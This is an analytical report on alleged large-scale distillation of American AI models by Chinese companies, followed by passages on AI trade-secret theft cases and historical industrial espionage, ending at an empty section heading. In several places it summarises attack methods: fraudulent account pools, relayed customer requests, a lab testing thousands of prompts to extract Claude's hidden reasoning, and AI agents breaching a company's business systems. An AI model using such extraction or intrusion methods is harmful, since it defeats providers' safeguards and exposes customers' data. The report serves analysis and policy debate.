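A rival can collect a model's answers without access to the developer's code or staff, and several Chinese companies appear to have done so on a large scale. Anthropic has attributed more than 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to them (an exchange is one request and one reply). In September 2026, three US agencies called distillation the "critical core" of how these companies develop AI. There is good evidence that the companies collected answers but little evidence that this made their models much better, and parts of the agencies' account don't fit the release dates of the models involved.

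### The accusations and the replies

DeepSeek was the first company to be suspected of distillation. In 2024, Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API, according to the law and policy site Just Security. When DeepSeek released R1, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" that it had distilled OpenAI's models.

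In a memo to a House of Representatives committee on 12 February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the work of American companies, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Google published a report the same day on attempts to clone its Gemini models. The company blamed "commercially motivated" actors without naming any, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning*.

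On 23 February, Anthropic attributed more than 150,000 exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. Moonshot and MiniMax mostly wanted examples of coding and tool use. DeepSeek wanted examples of reasoning, and also had Claude grade answers against lists of criteria and write replies to political questions that would pass Chinese censorship. MiniMax's campaign was still running when Anthropic found it, and MiniMax moved nearly half its requests to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

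In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of a larger campaign, which Uren puts at 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when the Chinese state newspaper Global Times published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quotes Tian Feng, who used to run a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, calling the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Anthropic has since accused SenseTime too.

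On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). In it, they accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. They thought the Chinese government probably knew about this.

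China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day. It called the claims groundless, said distillation was common practice that American companies also follow, and promised countermeasures if the US acted on the claims, according to Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. The charge of a double standard has some basis. Asked in court whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to train its own, Elon Musk answered "Partly," according to the blog DSHR (2026). In July, Beijing had already accused American companies of training on Chinese models, as Deccan Chronicle reported in *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026). None of this addresses the complaint about fake accounts, which is separate from whether distillation is normal.

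Anthropic reported the largest counts on 10 September. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba from May to July alone. It also describes how Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly relayed customer requests to Claude, and how MiniMax used a shell company to set up a reseller of American models. Anthropic believes the reseller's purpose was to harvest its customers' conversations.

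At the end of the month, OpenAI accused Moonshot of leading a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning. Downing (2026) reports in *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* that the campaign involved 16,000 extraction requests across 4,000 accounts. OpenAI tied a core cluster of this activity to Moonshot but offered no hard evidence for the link, according to Johnson (2026) in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*.

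Almost all these numbers come from the companies that say their models were distilled. SCSP describes its total of 44.8 million exchanges as providers' allegations, which nobody has independently verified. That total, published in October, leaves out Anthropic's September counts, which are several times larger.

### From exchanges to training data

Comparing these counts with known training sets requires converting exchanges into tokens. Anthropic has not published the lengths of the exchanges, so any conversion is a guess.

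Epoch AI estimated that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens, assuming 10 million exchanges of about 10,000 tokens each. Anthropic reported 13 million exchanges, which would put the average at about 7,700 tokens for the same total. Nathan Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* The table uses 7,700 as the low figure and 25,000 as the high one.

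| Company | Period or disclosure | Exchanges | Tokens, low (billions) | Tokens, high (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February disclosure | 150,000 | 1.2 | 3.8 |
| Moonshot | February disclosure | 3.4 million | 26 | 85 |
| MiniMax | February disclosure | 13 million | 100 | 325 |
| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | 222 | 720 |
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1,163 | 3,775 |
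| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 177 | 575 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 93 | 303 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 26 | 85 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 3 | 10 |

The two Alibaba rows overlap in time, so they should not be added together.

DeepSeek's first campaign comes to between 1.2 and 3.8 billion tokens. DeepSeek used about 4 billion to distil R1 into six smaller models, so even this small campaign could have produced a useful dataset. Lambert thought its effect would be negligible, because 150,000 examples are a small fraction of what training a language model takes. But *s1* got good results from 1,000 examples, so the volume alone doesn't show that the effect was negligible. The content of DeepSeek's requests supports Lambert's view better than their number does. DeepSeek already had a strong reasoning model,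 and some of its requests were for grading and political rewording, which would have taught a student model little about reasoning.

Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, thought data on the scale of MiniMax's 100 billion tokens could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. He compared the volume with Olmo 3's SFT set of 20 billion tokens and said that ten times as much would be a reasonable size.

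His judgement of DeepSeek is also out of date. DeepSeek's whole February count was the size of R1's distillation set. Its count for two weeks in July was 80 times as large, which is roughly the size of MiniMax's.

Even on the low assumption, Alibaba's total is more than a trillion tokens, about a fifth of Olmo 3's pretraining mix. Published fine-tuning sets are far smaller, so either Alibaba trained on Claude's answers much earlier in development than is usual, or it never used most of the exchanges as training examples. The second explanation seems more likely.

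Much of this traffic consisted of long tasks in which the model used tools. Each step in such a task is a separate exchange, and each request usually repeats the conversation so far. If a typical coding task took 50 steps, 151 million exchanges would be about 3 million tasks, and most of the tokens would be repeats. That is still many tasks, but they would contain far less new text than the table implies.

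The companies also used Claude for work that produced no answers to copy. Alibaba used it to build the infrastructure for developing its models. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in one ten-day period, but Anthropic is sure only that Moonshot kept "at least a portion" of those exchanges. Attempts to extract reasoning often failed, and a careful developer would discard many of the answers that did come back.

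Anthropic's counts may understate how much model output the companies obtained, because Anthropic can count only what it detects and can attribute. The counts also omit answers from OpenAI's and Google's models, and conversations that the companies bought from resellers. SenseTime bought some of its training data from resellers.

The 16,000 requests OpenAI reported would amount to at most 0.4 billion tokens, at 25,000 tokens each, which is less than any row in the table. But the requests were meant to extract hidden reasoning, so each successful one may have been much more valuable than an ordinary exchange.

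### The "critical core" claim

The three agencies argue that the "sheer scale" and sophistication of the campaigns show distillation to be the core of these companies' development rather than a supplement. This doesn't follow, because scale shows only that a company thinks distillation is worth doing, and answers are cheap enough that a company might collect them for a modest benefit. To show that distillation was the core, the agencies would have to compare it with the companies' other work, such as pretraining, RL and architecture research, which they don't do.

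Their most specific evidence is a list of 12 American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025. Few of the 12 models had been released by then.

| When the teacher came out | Models on the agencies' list |
|---|---|
| Before V3 and R1 | GPT-4, GPT-4o, "GPT-4 Mini" (if this means GPT-4o mini) |
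| February to May 2025 | Claude 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview, "GPT-4 Nano" (if this means GPT-4.1 nano) |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 |
| August and September 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

At least nine of the 12 came out after R1, so they can't have helped to train it. Three also came out after any reasonable definition of mid-2025, so either the list or the period is wrong.

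The agencies may have used "R1" and "V3" to mean whole families of models. DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025 and released V3.1 in August and V3.2 in December, and it could have trained V3.2 on outputs from every model on the list. This reading would make the list possible, but the stated period still wouldn't fit.

It would also leave largely unexplained the original R1, the model that brought DeepSeek close to the frontier. The possible teachers on the agencies' list from before January 2025 were not reasoning models. GPT-4o could have supplied general writing or graded answers, but it was far worse than R1 at competition mathematics and could hardly have shown it how to reason through such problems. The obvious candidate is OpenAI's o1, whose preview came out four months before R1, but it isn't on the list. Lambert recalls that OpenAI accused DeepSeek at the time of extracting o1's hidden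 reasoning.

Other parts of the advisory have similar problems. The agencies list Gemini 3 Pro among the models that MiniMax used to improve its M2, but M2 came out in October 2025 and Gemini 3 Pro in November, though the agencies might again mean a later version of M2. Their list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gave away, so anyone could train on its answers without deceiving a provider. It also includes GPT-3, a 2020 model whose answers would have been very poor training data by 2025. These look like compilation errors, and they don't show that the campaigns were imaginary, but they make it hard to rely on the advisory for which models were trained on which others' answers.

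The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it omits the true cost of the data that DeepSeek took. The figure does omit a lot, including the research that came before the training run. But at GPT-4o's list price at the time, $10 per million output tokens, 4 billion tokens of answers would have cost only $40,000. The omitted data cost is large only if it includes what OpenAI spent on developing the teacher model.

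The agencies claim "significantly shorter AI development timelines" and lower costs from distillation, but give no figures in months or dollars and no method for estimating them. Anthropic is equally vague when it writes about copying capabilities at a fraction of the time and cost. A government official could not learn from either document whether blocking distillation would set Chinese companies back by two weeks or by a year.

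### How much Chinese models owe to distillation

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, makes the best general argument that distillation matters a lot. CNAS (2026) points out that answers from American models are generated on American chips, so collecting them leaves Chinese companies' own scarce chips free for other work. Once one Chinese company has trained a better model on those answers, others can distil that model freely, so a successful campaign could also help companies that never ran one.

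Lambert accepts much of this. He describes distillation as a shortcut to more computing power, and notes that a company can get round a ban on using an API far more easily than it can smuggle in tens of thousands of chips. He still doesn't consider distillation a crucial factor in Chinese companies' post-training, and he doubts that anyone could easily measure its effect on how far behind they are. Turning another model's answers into a better model is a research problem, because some teachers unexpectedly make a student worse. Most of the computing in RL also goes to generating the student's own attempts, which a teacher can't do for it.

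Beren Millidge, a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, goes further, arguing that people have oversold the effect of distillation and that Chinese progress would not slow much without it. Like Lambert, he thinks a teacher's answers mainly give a model a starting point, and that the large gains come from RL. A company without a teacher could reach the same starting point by sampling many attempts from its own model and training on the best ones. This would take more computing power but wouldn't require anyone's permission. DeepSeek's success in training its base model with RL alone supports this view.

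Millidge also compares distillation with the way American companies pay firms like Scale, Surge and Mercor billions of dollars for experts to solve problems and write down their reasoning. Chinese companies get similar material from American models because it is cheaper, but China has plenty of experts they could hire instead. On this view, cutting off access to the models would make good examples more expensive but still obtainable.

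Millidge's case is weakest on what limits RL. He lists the variety of tasks, how hard they are to cheat on and how reliable the checks are, and says that companies have to build the tasks and checks themselves. According to Anthropic, however, Chinese companies were using Claude to build them. Alibaba used it to help develop RL environments, Z.ai to write tasks, solutions and tests, and Xiaomi to reconstruct software environments from transcripts of its users' coding sessions. A company that lost access to the best American models would therefore lose help with engineering as well as outputs to train on. It could use a Chinese model for the engineering instead, though the model would do the work somewhat less well.

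Whether this counts as distillation depends partly on the definition, since ordinary customers also use Claude to write code and tests. But it is part of what a rival gains from access to a frontier model, and most debate about distillation leaves it out.

Everyone in this argument has a stake in it. Anthropic supports export controls on chips and has argued that the campaigns strengthen the case for them, because distillation makes Chinese progress look more independent than it is. Millidge says that Zyphra also prefers to train on other models' answers, and Olmo 3, which Lambert worked on, was trained on outputs from several companies' models. Even so, Lambert's and Millidge's arguments about post-training are easier to check, because they rest largely on published experiments, than the claims about what Chinese companies gained, which rest mostly on data that only the providers and the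 US government hold.

### Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3

The facts are most sharply disputed in the case of Moonshot's Kimi K3. On 22 July, Michael Kratsios, head of the White House's science and technology office, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a large scale and said it had built an internal platform for distilling American models (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*).

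Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, responded that Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so the accusation would mean Moonshot had researched, distilled, trained and released a frontier model in 15 days. He joked that this would be a Guinness record, as Wallstreetcn reported in *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that outside researchers also pointed to the lack of evidence, and that some credited K3's own technical innovations.

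Xia's starting date of 1 July is probably wrong. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) reports that the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models on 12 June, and that they returned on 1 July. The matching date suggests that Fable 5 was one of them, in which case Moonshot could have started collecting its answers before 12 June.

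Moonshot also didn't need to build a whole model in that time, since it would have finished pretraining K3 earlier and could have added Fable's answers during post-training. The larger Olmo 3 model completed all its post-training in about nine days, and MiniMax took a day to redirect its requests to a new Claude model. Some Fable data could therefore have reached K3, but Moonshot would have had to hurry, because K3 is much larger than Olmo 3 and probably still had a long stretch of RL to complete.

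Lambert concluded from the timeline that Fable 5 "likely had no impact" on K3 as a teacher model, though it could help later models. K3.1 Pro is an obvious candidate because Moonshot made it by training K3 further and had until October to do so.

The agencies nevertheless repeated the accusation on 8 September, stating that Moonshot "extracted significant Claude Fable 5 data to train its Kimi-K3 model". Anthropic's report, published two days later, does not support this claim. It covers December 2025 to August 2026 and mentions only one distillation case involving Fable or the related Mythos models, an attempt by Z.ai. Z.ai wanted Fable's cybersecurity skills, but found that the model's safeguards spoiled the results and switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another company's model. Anthropic's account of Moonshot does not mention Fable. In the ten days it describes in detail, the vast majority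 of the requests that Moonshot relayed went to Opus.

On the public evidence, Opus is a much more likely teacher for K3 than Fable 5. Anthropic counted 23 million exchanges with Moonshot between May and July, some of them before K3's release. Xia's reply about the 15 days does not rule out distillation from Opus. However, the agencies may have intelligence that Anthropic lacks or chose not to publish, and Moonshot could have reached Fable through a reseller without Anthropic noticing who the customer was.

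### What a provider can observe

A provider can see who sends requests, how many they send and roughly what they want. This was enough for Anthropic to make a good case about intent. One Chinese lab tested more than 12,000 requests, each trying a different way to make Claude reveal its reasoning, and then used the few that worked in a larger campaign, which is hard to explain innocently.

A provider can sometimes learn more because its rivals use its model to do their work. SenseTime had Claude write the software for its distillation project and then start and monitor the training runs. Similar access may be the basis for Anthropic's claim that Alibaba trained Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 on Claude's reasoning, though Anthropic doesn't explain its evidence. The dates also limit this claim, because Qwen3.7-Max came out in May, and most of the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic counted between May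 and July came too late to help train it.

Outsiders can look for signs of distillation in a model's outputs. Some Chinese models produce text identifying themselves as Claude, which Lambert attributes to SFT on Claude's outputs. Epoch AI describes a comparison of the words and phrases that different models overuse. The comparison suggests that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Gemini's. Epoch wasn't sure how much weight to give it, having also heard suggestions that Anthropic trained on DeepSeek's outputs. At best, these methods show that one model was trained on another's text, some of which could have come from public web pages. They can't show how much that text improved the model.

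To measure that, someone would have to train the same student with and without the collected answers. Only the accused companies could do this with their own models. Anthropic ran its own experiments and found "significant uplift" from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. It doesn't say how large the uplift was, and a company with a better base model or better RL than Anthropic's test student would gain less.

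Z.ai's GLM-5.3 comes closest to showing a direct link between a campaign and a capability. Before its release, Z.ai built hacking challenges from public data on software vulnerabilities and collected solutions to them from another American company's model. By the end of September, Anthropic was warning that GLM-5.3 rivalled its own Claude Mythos at hacking (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). The challenges would have been just as useful for RL, though, and a company that cared enough about hacking to run this campaign was presumably working on it in other ways too. Nobody outside Z.ai can tell how good GLM-5.3 would have been without the American model's solutions.

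A long interruption in distillation would reveal more about how much Chinese companies depend on it. In April, Kratsios predicted that the abilities of distilled models might not hold up as detection improves, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Millidge predicts that Chinese companies would barely slow down. If American providers managed to block collection for a year, the gap between Chinese and American models should widen noticeably if Kratsios is right and hardly at all if Millidge is. Such a complete block is unlikely while resellers keep opening new accounts. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool.

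## Stolen code, departing employees and the record of industrial espionage

Distillation takes only the outputs a model gives its customers. Employees and intruders can also take a company's code, design documents and internal discussions, and several have done so. No one has shown that theft in any known AI case improved a rival's model or led to an earlier release. Better measurements come from older technologies, where copying cut followers' time by roughly a fifth to a third. People with the right experience often had knowledge that the documents left out.

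### Google's supercomputer files

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer for its data centres. From May 2022 he copied text from internal documents into the notes app on his work laptop, saved the notes as PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. By the following spring he had transferred 1,255 documents with about 14,000 pages, according to the government's count, reported in Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. The trial concerned 105 of those documents.

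The files described the hardware and software used to train large models. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, they covered Google's own AI chips (Tensor Processing Units), its systems built from graphics chips, its network cards, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one computer. The department's list includes no weights, training data or model recipes. Chip designs might still be more valuable to a Chinese company than a model recipe, because export controls limit which chips it can buy.

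While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then founded another, Zhisuan. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Bloomberg Law's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reported that the two sides disagreed at trial about what the files were worth. The government's experts said the files would let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process" for a machine that took Google more than ten years. His lawyer said that Ding never used, transferred or tried to sell them. The lawyer also pointed out that more than 160,000 employees could open many of the documents and that patents already disclosed some of the contents.

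Both accounts can be true, because the experts were describing what a capable holder could do with the files. A start-up still looking for investors can do little with a chip design it cannot manufacture.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors hadn't proved that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The judge had already found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). But the trial evidence also showed that the theft was "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", a description quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google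 Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

Ding was sentenced to one day less than a year in prison and ordered to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). He is appealing. In October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan and four entities connected with MiraclePlus, a Chinese investor in start-ups, accusing them of taking part in or supporting the theft (China Money Network, *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets*, 2026). Neither the trial nor the sanctions produced evidence that Zhisuan built anything with Google's designs.

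### xAI's source code

Xuechen Li was in a much better position to help a competitor. He was one of xAI's first 20 or so engineers, he worked on training its Grok models, and he had access to the company's entire technology, according to xAI's *Complaint* (2025). xAI alleges that he copied confidential files on 25 July 2025, the day he received the last of about $7 million from selling his shares. He resigned three days later, after accepting a job at OpenAI.

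xAI found the copying on 11 August in a routine review of security logs, as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025) reported. It says that Li then admitted the theft in a handwritten note, but Li has since denied wrongdoing. The haul allegedly included all of xAI's source code, according to Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, an analysis by an American law firm.

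xAI claimed that a competitor with the stolen secrets, such as OpenAI, could avoid years of engineering work and billions of dollars in research spending. It gave no calculation, and its own history makes the claim hard to believe. The same complaint boasts that xAI took only two years to go from entering the market to building arguably the most advanced model in the world. A company that started from nothing could hardly possess secrets that would save OpenAI, already at the frontier, several years. On Epoch AI's index, no released model since GPT-4 has led for much more than three months. xAI's code might have saved a weaker company far more, but only one with the chips to run it.

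OpenAI probably never had a chance to use the files. xAI obtained a court order that kept Li from starting work at OpenAI, and OpenAI withdrew its offer. xAI also sued OpenAI, citing eight employees who had left for OpenAI around the same time, one of whom had also allegedly copied source code. Judge Rita Lin dismissed that suit in February 2026 and issued a final dismissal in June.

The June ruling concerned a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. According to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), xAI argued that OpenAI was behind in reinforcement learning and wanted what Li knew about it. Judge Lin found that employers routinely ask candidates about past work, and that this was not enough to infer that OpenAI had pushed Li to leak anything confidential. Candidates can legally say a good deal in such a conversation. California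 law also rejects the argument that an employee who moves to a similar job will inevitably use the old employer's secrets, so a company there has to show that its competitor acquired, disclosed or used them.

### How a court can infer that someone used a secret

In older cases, copying often left visible traces. Beck Reed Riden describes a suit in which a competitor's software had the same odd bugs as the original. In another, the self-driving car company WeRide accused its former chief executive of taking its code to a new company, AllRide. AllRide demonstrated advanced driving ten weeks after another WeRide executive, also accused of copying code, left. WeRide's expert said nobody could have developed this independently in ten weeks. AllRide also mounted its radar on the front of the roof, where WeRide's code needed it to be but most competitors didn't put it.

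The judge accepted this as grounds for a preliminary injunction. The evidence comes closer than any of the AI cases to showing that stolen code saved time, but it rests on one side's expert, and AllRide had allegedly taken WeRide's employees as well as its code.

The same reasoning would rarely work for a language model. Several companies usually reach a new level of capability within months of one another, so a model that arrived ten weeks early because of a theft wouldn't look impossibly early. A model's weights also don't show whose training code produced them. A plaintiff would need the competitor's internal records, and courts grant access to those only if the plaintiff already has a plausible case. The lack of a proven gain is therefore weak evidence that nobody gained. That evidence is strongest in Li's case, because he never started the new job.

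### A forum, a coding tool and an office network

In early 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details of its AI designs from a forum where employees discussed their work. Cade Metz of the *New York Times* revealed this in July 2024. The intruder didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. OpenAI told its staff but not the public or the FBI, because it believed the intruder was a private individual without ties to a foreign government.

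Nobody has publicly linked a competitor's product to that intrusion. Forum posts could still have been very valuable in early 2023, when GPT-4 was about to put OpenAI roughly a year ahead. A lab that was behind would have learned which approaches to pursue from a few paragraphs about what had worked, though the same posts would be nearly worthless now.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is a clearer case because everyone received the same material at once. At the end of March 2026, Anthropic accidentally included a debugging file in a routine release that anyone could use to reconstruct roughly half a million lines of the program's source code. Anthropic called the release a packaging error and had many copies taken down, but by then developers had shared the code widely and begun rewriting it in other languages.

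The program is scaffolding that runs on the customer's computer, carries out the model's commands and decides which parts of a session to keep when it gets too long. The model stayed on Anthropic's servers. If much of Claude's coding ability lay in the scaffolding, competitors could have copied that ability within weeks.

Running a competing model on the same software tasks, first with its own scaffolding and then with Claude Code's, would measure how much the leaked code helps a competitor. The reports of the leak included no such comparison, only counts of how many times the code was copied and liked.

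Competitors probably gained little from the leak of Claude Code's source. OpenAI and Google give away the source of their own coding agents, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, which they would be unlikely to do if it held much of their advantage. Moonshot and Z.ai had also been letting customers run Claude Code with a Chinese model in place of Claude since 2025, so they already had the benefit of the program without its source. The leak added a readable account of Anthropic's design choices and some unreleased features, which might save a competitor's product team some experiments but couldn't make a weaker model better at finding a bug.

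The October 2026 intrusion into Anthropic's business systems exposed even less that a rival could use for training. eSecurity Planet reported in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* that AI agents run by Cathedral, a security start-up, got in through third-party software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed that the intrusion exposed some customer contact and account details, but said that it did not affect weights, source code or conversations and that Cathedral had overstated the risk. Cathedral's researchers were looking for weaknesses, and there is no sign that a competitor received anything. A spy with the same access would probably have been most interested in the messages, for the same reason as with OpenAI's forum, and in the salary records, which would help them decide whom to recruit.

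### What East Germany's spies achieved

Economists have measured the effect of espionage where a spy agency's records survived. For *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (2020), Albrecht Glitz and Erik Meyersson used a database in which the foreign intelligence arm of the Stasi, East Germany's secret service, had logged the items its informants delivered. They matched everything logged from 1970 to 1989 to branches of industry, then compared the amount of information that arrived for each branch with the later change in the productivity gap between West and East Germany in that branch. They measured productivity as total factor productivity, which is how much an industry produces from a given amount of labour and capital.

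The gap narrowed more where more information had arrived. Glitz and Meyersson estimated that without the spying, the average gap at the end of the Cold War would have been 13.3 percentage points larger. The state may have sent its spies to the industries where it was also investing most, which would exaggerate the effect. The result held when Glitz and Meyersson accounted for several other ways technology could have crossed the border.

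That is a real gain, but it took two decades of spying across most of the economy, and East German industry was still far behind when the state collapsed. Computer chips were a priority for both the spies and the planners. In 1988, after years of copying and smuggling Western technology, East Germany presented a prototype one-megabit memory chip, when Japanese companies were already mass-producing chips of that capacity. This precedent suggests that building a chip industry from files like Ding's would be difficult.

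Two of the more detailed findings probably carry over to AI. A relatively small number of high-quality items produced most of the benefit, which fits the earlier evidence that a short recipe can be more useful than terabytes of raw text. The benefit was also largest in industries that were already close to the West German level. By analogy, Moonshot would gain more from a stolen OpenAI document than a company that has never trained a large model would.

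The size of the effect carries over to AI much less well. East German factories were short of parts and had no competitors, so they were slow to use what they received. An AI company could try a stolen technique on a small model the same afternoon. But an industrial process from 1975 might still be useful in 1985, whereas many AI techniques go out of date within a year.

### How quickly technology leaks without spies

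Stealing a secret gains the thief only the time until it would have leaked anyway. For *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985), the economist Edwin Mansfield asked 100 American companies how long leaks took. Competitors typically learned of a decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months. They learned in detail how a new product or process worked within about a year. The information spread through suppliers, customers, patents, employees who changed jobs, conversations between engineers, and reverse engineering of finished products.

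Knowing how something works is only part of copying it. In an earlier study of 48 new products, Mansfield and two colleagues found that even with the finished product in front of them, imitators spent on average about 65% of what the innovator had spent and took about 70% as long.

Secrets leak faster in AI than they did in the chemical industry in the 1980s, because AI companies publish more, customers can test a new model on the day it comes out, and staff move constantly between a handful of employers. Chinese models lag the leader by seven months on average, which includes the time needed both to learn what the leader did and to train a model that does it. A stolen AI secret therefore stays secret for less time.

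An AI imitator could save more money than the 35% that Mansfield's imitators saved, because they still had to develop their own production methods and build factories. In AI, the final training run is only about a tenth to a quarter of a developer's R&D computing bill, so there is more experimentation to skip. But skipping it requires detailed knowledge of the process, and Mansfield's imitators mostly had the product.

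### The Soviet atomic bomb

The best-known case of a state stealing a technology is the Soviet atomic bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, and several other spies gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb that the United States dropped on Nagasaki. The first Soviet bomb, tested on 29 August 1949, was essentially a copy.

The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), estimated the time saved at one to two years. A US congressional committee had concluded in 1951 that it was at least 18 months. One reason the estimates are fairly close is that Soviet physicists also worked on their own design, which provides a comparison. It was lighter and about twice as powerful, and they tested it in September 1951. Without the stolen design, their first bomb would probably have been like this one.

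The Soviet crash programme began in August 1945, so it took four years with the stolen design and might have taken five or six without it. The theft therefore saved one or two years, between a fifth and a third of the time. It didn't save more because the slowest part of the work was obtaining uranium and turning it into plutonium in reactors, and Fuchs's documents couldn't supply either material. Igor Kurchatov, the programme's scientific leader, reportedly said that the uranium Soviet troops found in Germany, a hundred or so tons of ore products, had saved about a year.

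Computing power plays a similar part in AI, since a recipe doesn't supply chips either. If a stolen recipe cut a seven-month lag by the same fraction, it would save six to ten weeks. This rough figure is not far from the month or two that a stolen recipe could save at the pace of Kimi K3.

Distrust and secrecy also slowed the Soviet programme. The material might have been a deliberate deception, so the scientists rechecked the important results, and most of them didn't know where the ideas had come from. A company using a stolen recipe would also have to run its own tests and hide the source from many of its engineers, although tests are much quicker with a small language model than with plutonium.

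The analogy is weakest on what counts as success. The Soviet Union needed a bomb that worked, and a copy of a four-year-old design served that purpose. A government that wants a model for one task, such as finding software vulnerabilities, is in a similar position. A company that sells access to its models has to keep up with competitors that release new models every few months, so a single theft helps it much less.

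### What files leave out

Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell." Such tacit knowledge is skill that people acquire by practice or by working with someone who has it, and that they can't fully write down.

In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins followed British laboratories that were trying to build a new type of gas laser. The design was public, but nobody he studied got a laser to work from published articles alone. Everyone who succeeded had been in contact with a person who had already built one. Even with that contact, some attempts still failed because the builders didn't know which details mattered. For instance, the length of one electrical lead turned out to be critical, but nobody had thought to mention it.

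AI development has less of this problem, because much of the knowledge is written into software. Unlike a laser blueprint, a training script contains every setting, including the ones its author never thought about, and it does the same thing on a thief's machine if the chips are the same, as the NanoGPT scripts did for Zhao and colleagues.

The script leaves out the judgement that went into it. An engineer who has supervised large training runs can often tell a harmless jump in the error from the start of a collapse. She also knows which small experiments misled the team and what to change when the company moves to different chips. Fable 5.1 gave up on SDPO after a few bad results, but might have continued after a single conversation with someone who had made the method work. This know-how also helps with the next model, for which no stolen script exists yet.

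That is the main reason to think hiring can transfer more than theft. A new employee can answer questions, notice when a colleague is about to repeat an old mistake, and adapt a method to the new employer's systems. The move is also legal if she brings no files and keeps the old employer's secrets. In practice, nobody can separate the general skills she learned in her old job from the secrets she learned there.

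Stolen files can contain more than a departing employee remembers or ever knew. Nobody can memorise a large codebase or a million training examples, and an engineer at a large company may know only her own part of the system. According to Bloomberg Law, the prosecutor in Ding's case said Ding wanted "more from himself than what his knowledge and experience could get him". As one software engineer, Ding could not have known the whole design of Google's supercomputers, so he took documents about the parts he hadn't built.

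The most damaging loss is therefore probably an experienced person who also brings the files, which is what xAI alleged about Li. But the history of the atomic bomb suggests that people aren't always more valuable than documents. British physicists came home from Los Alamos knowing a great deal, but the United States cut off further cooperation in 1946. Britain decided to build a bomb in January 1947 and tested one in October 1952, taking longer than the Soviet programme, which had stolen documents. The comparison is rough because the Soviet effort was far larger, but it suggests that neither experienced people nor documents can make up for a shortage of money and material.

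## What security experts advise, and what protection costs

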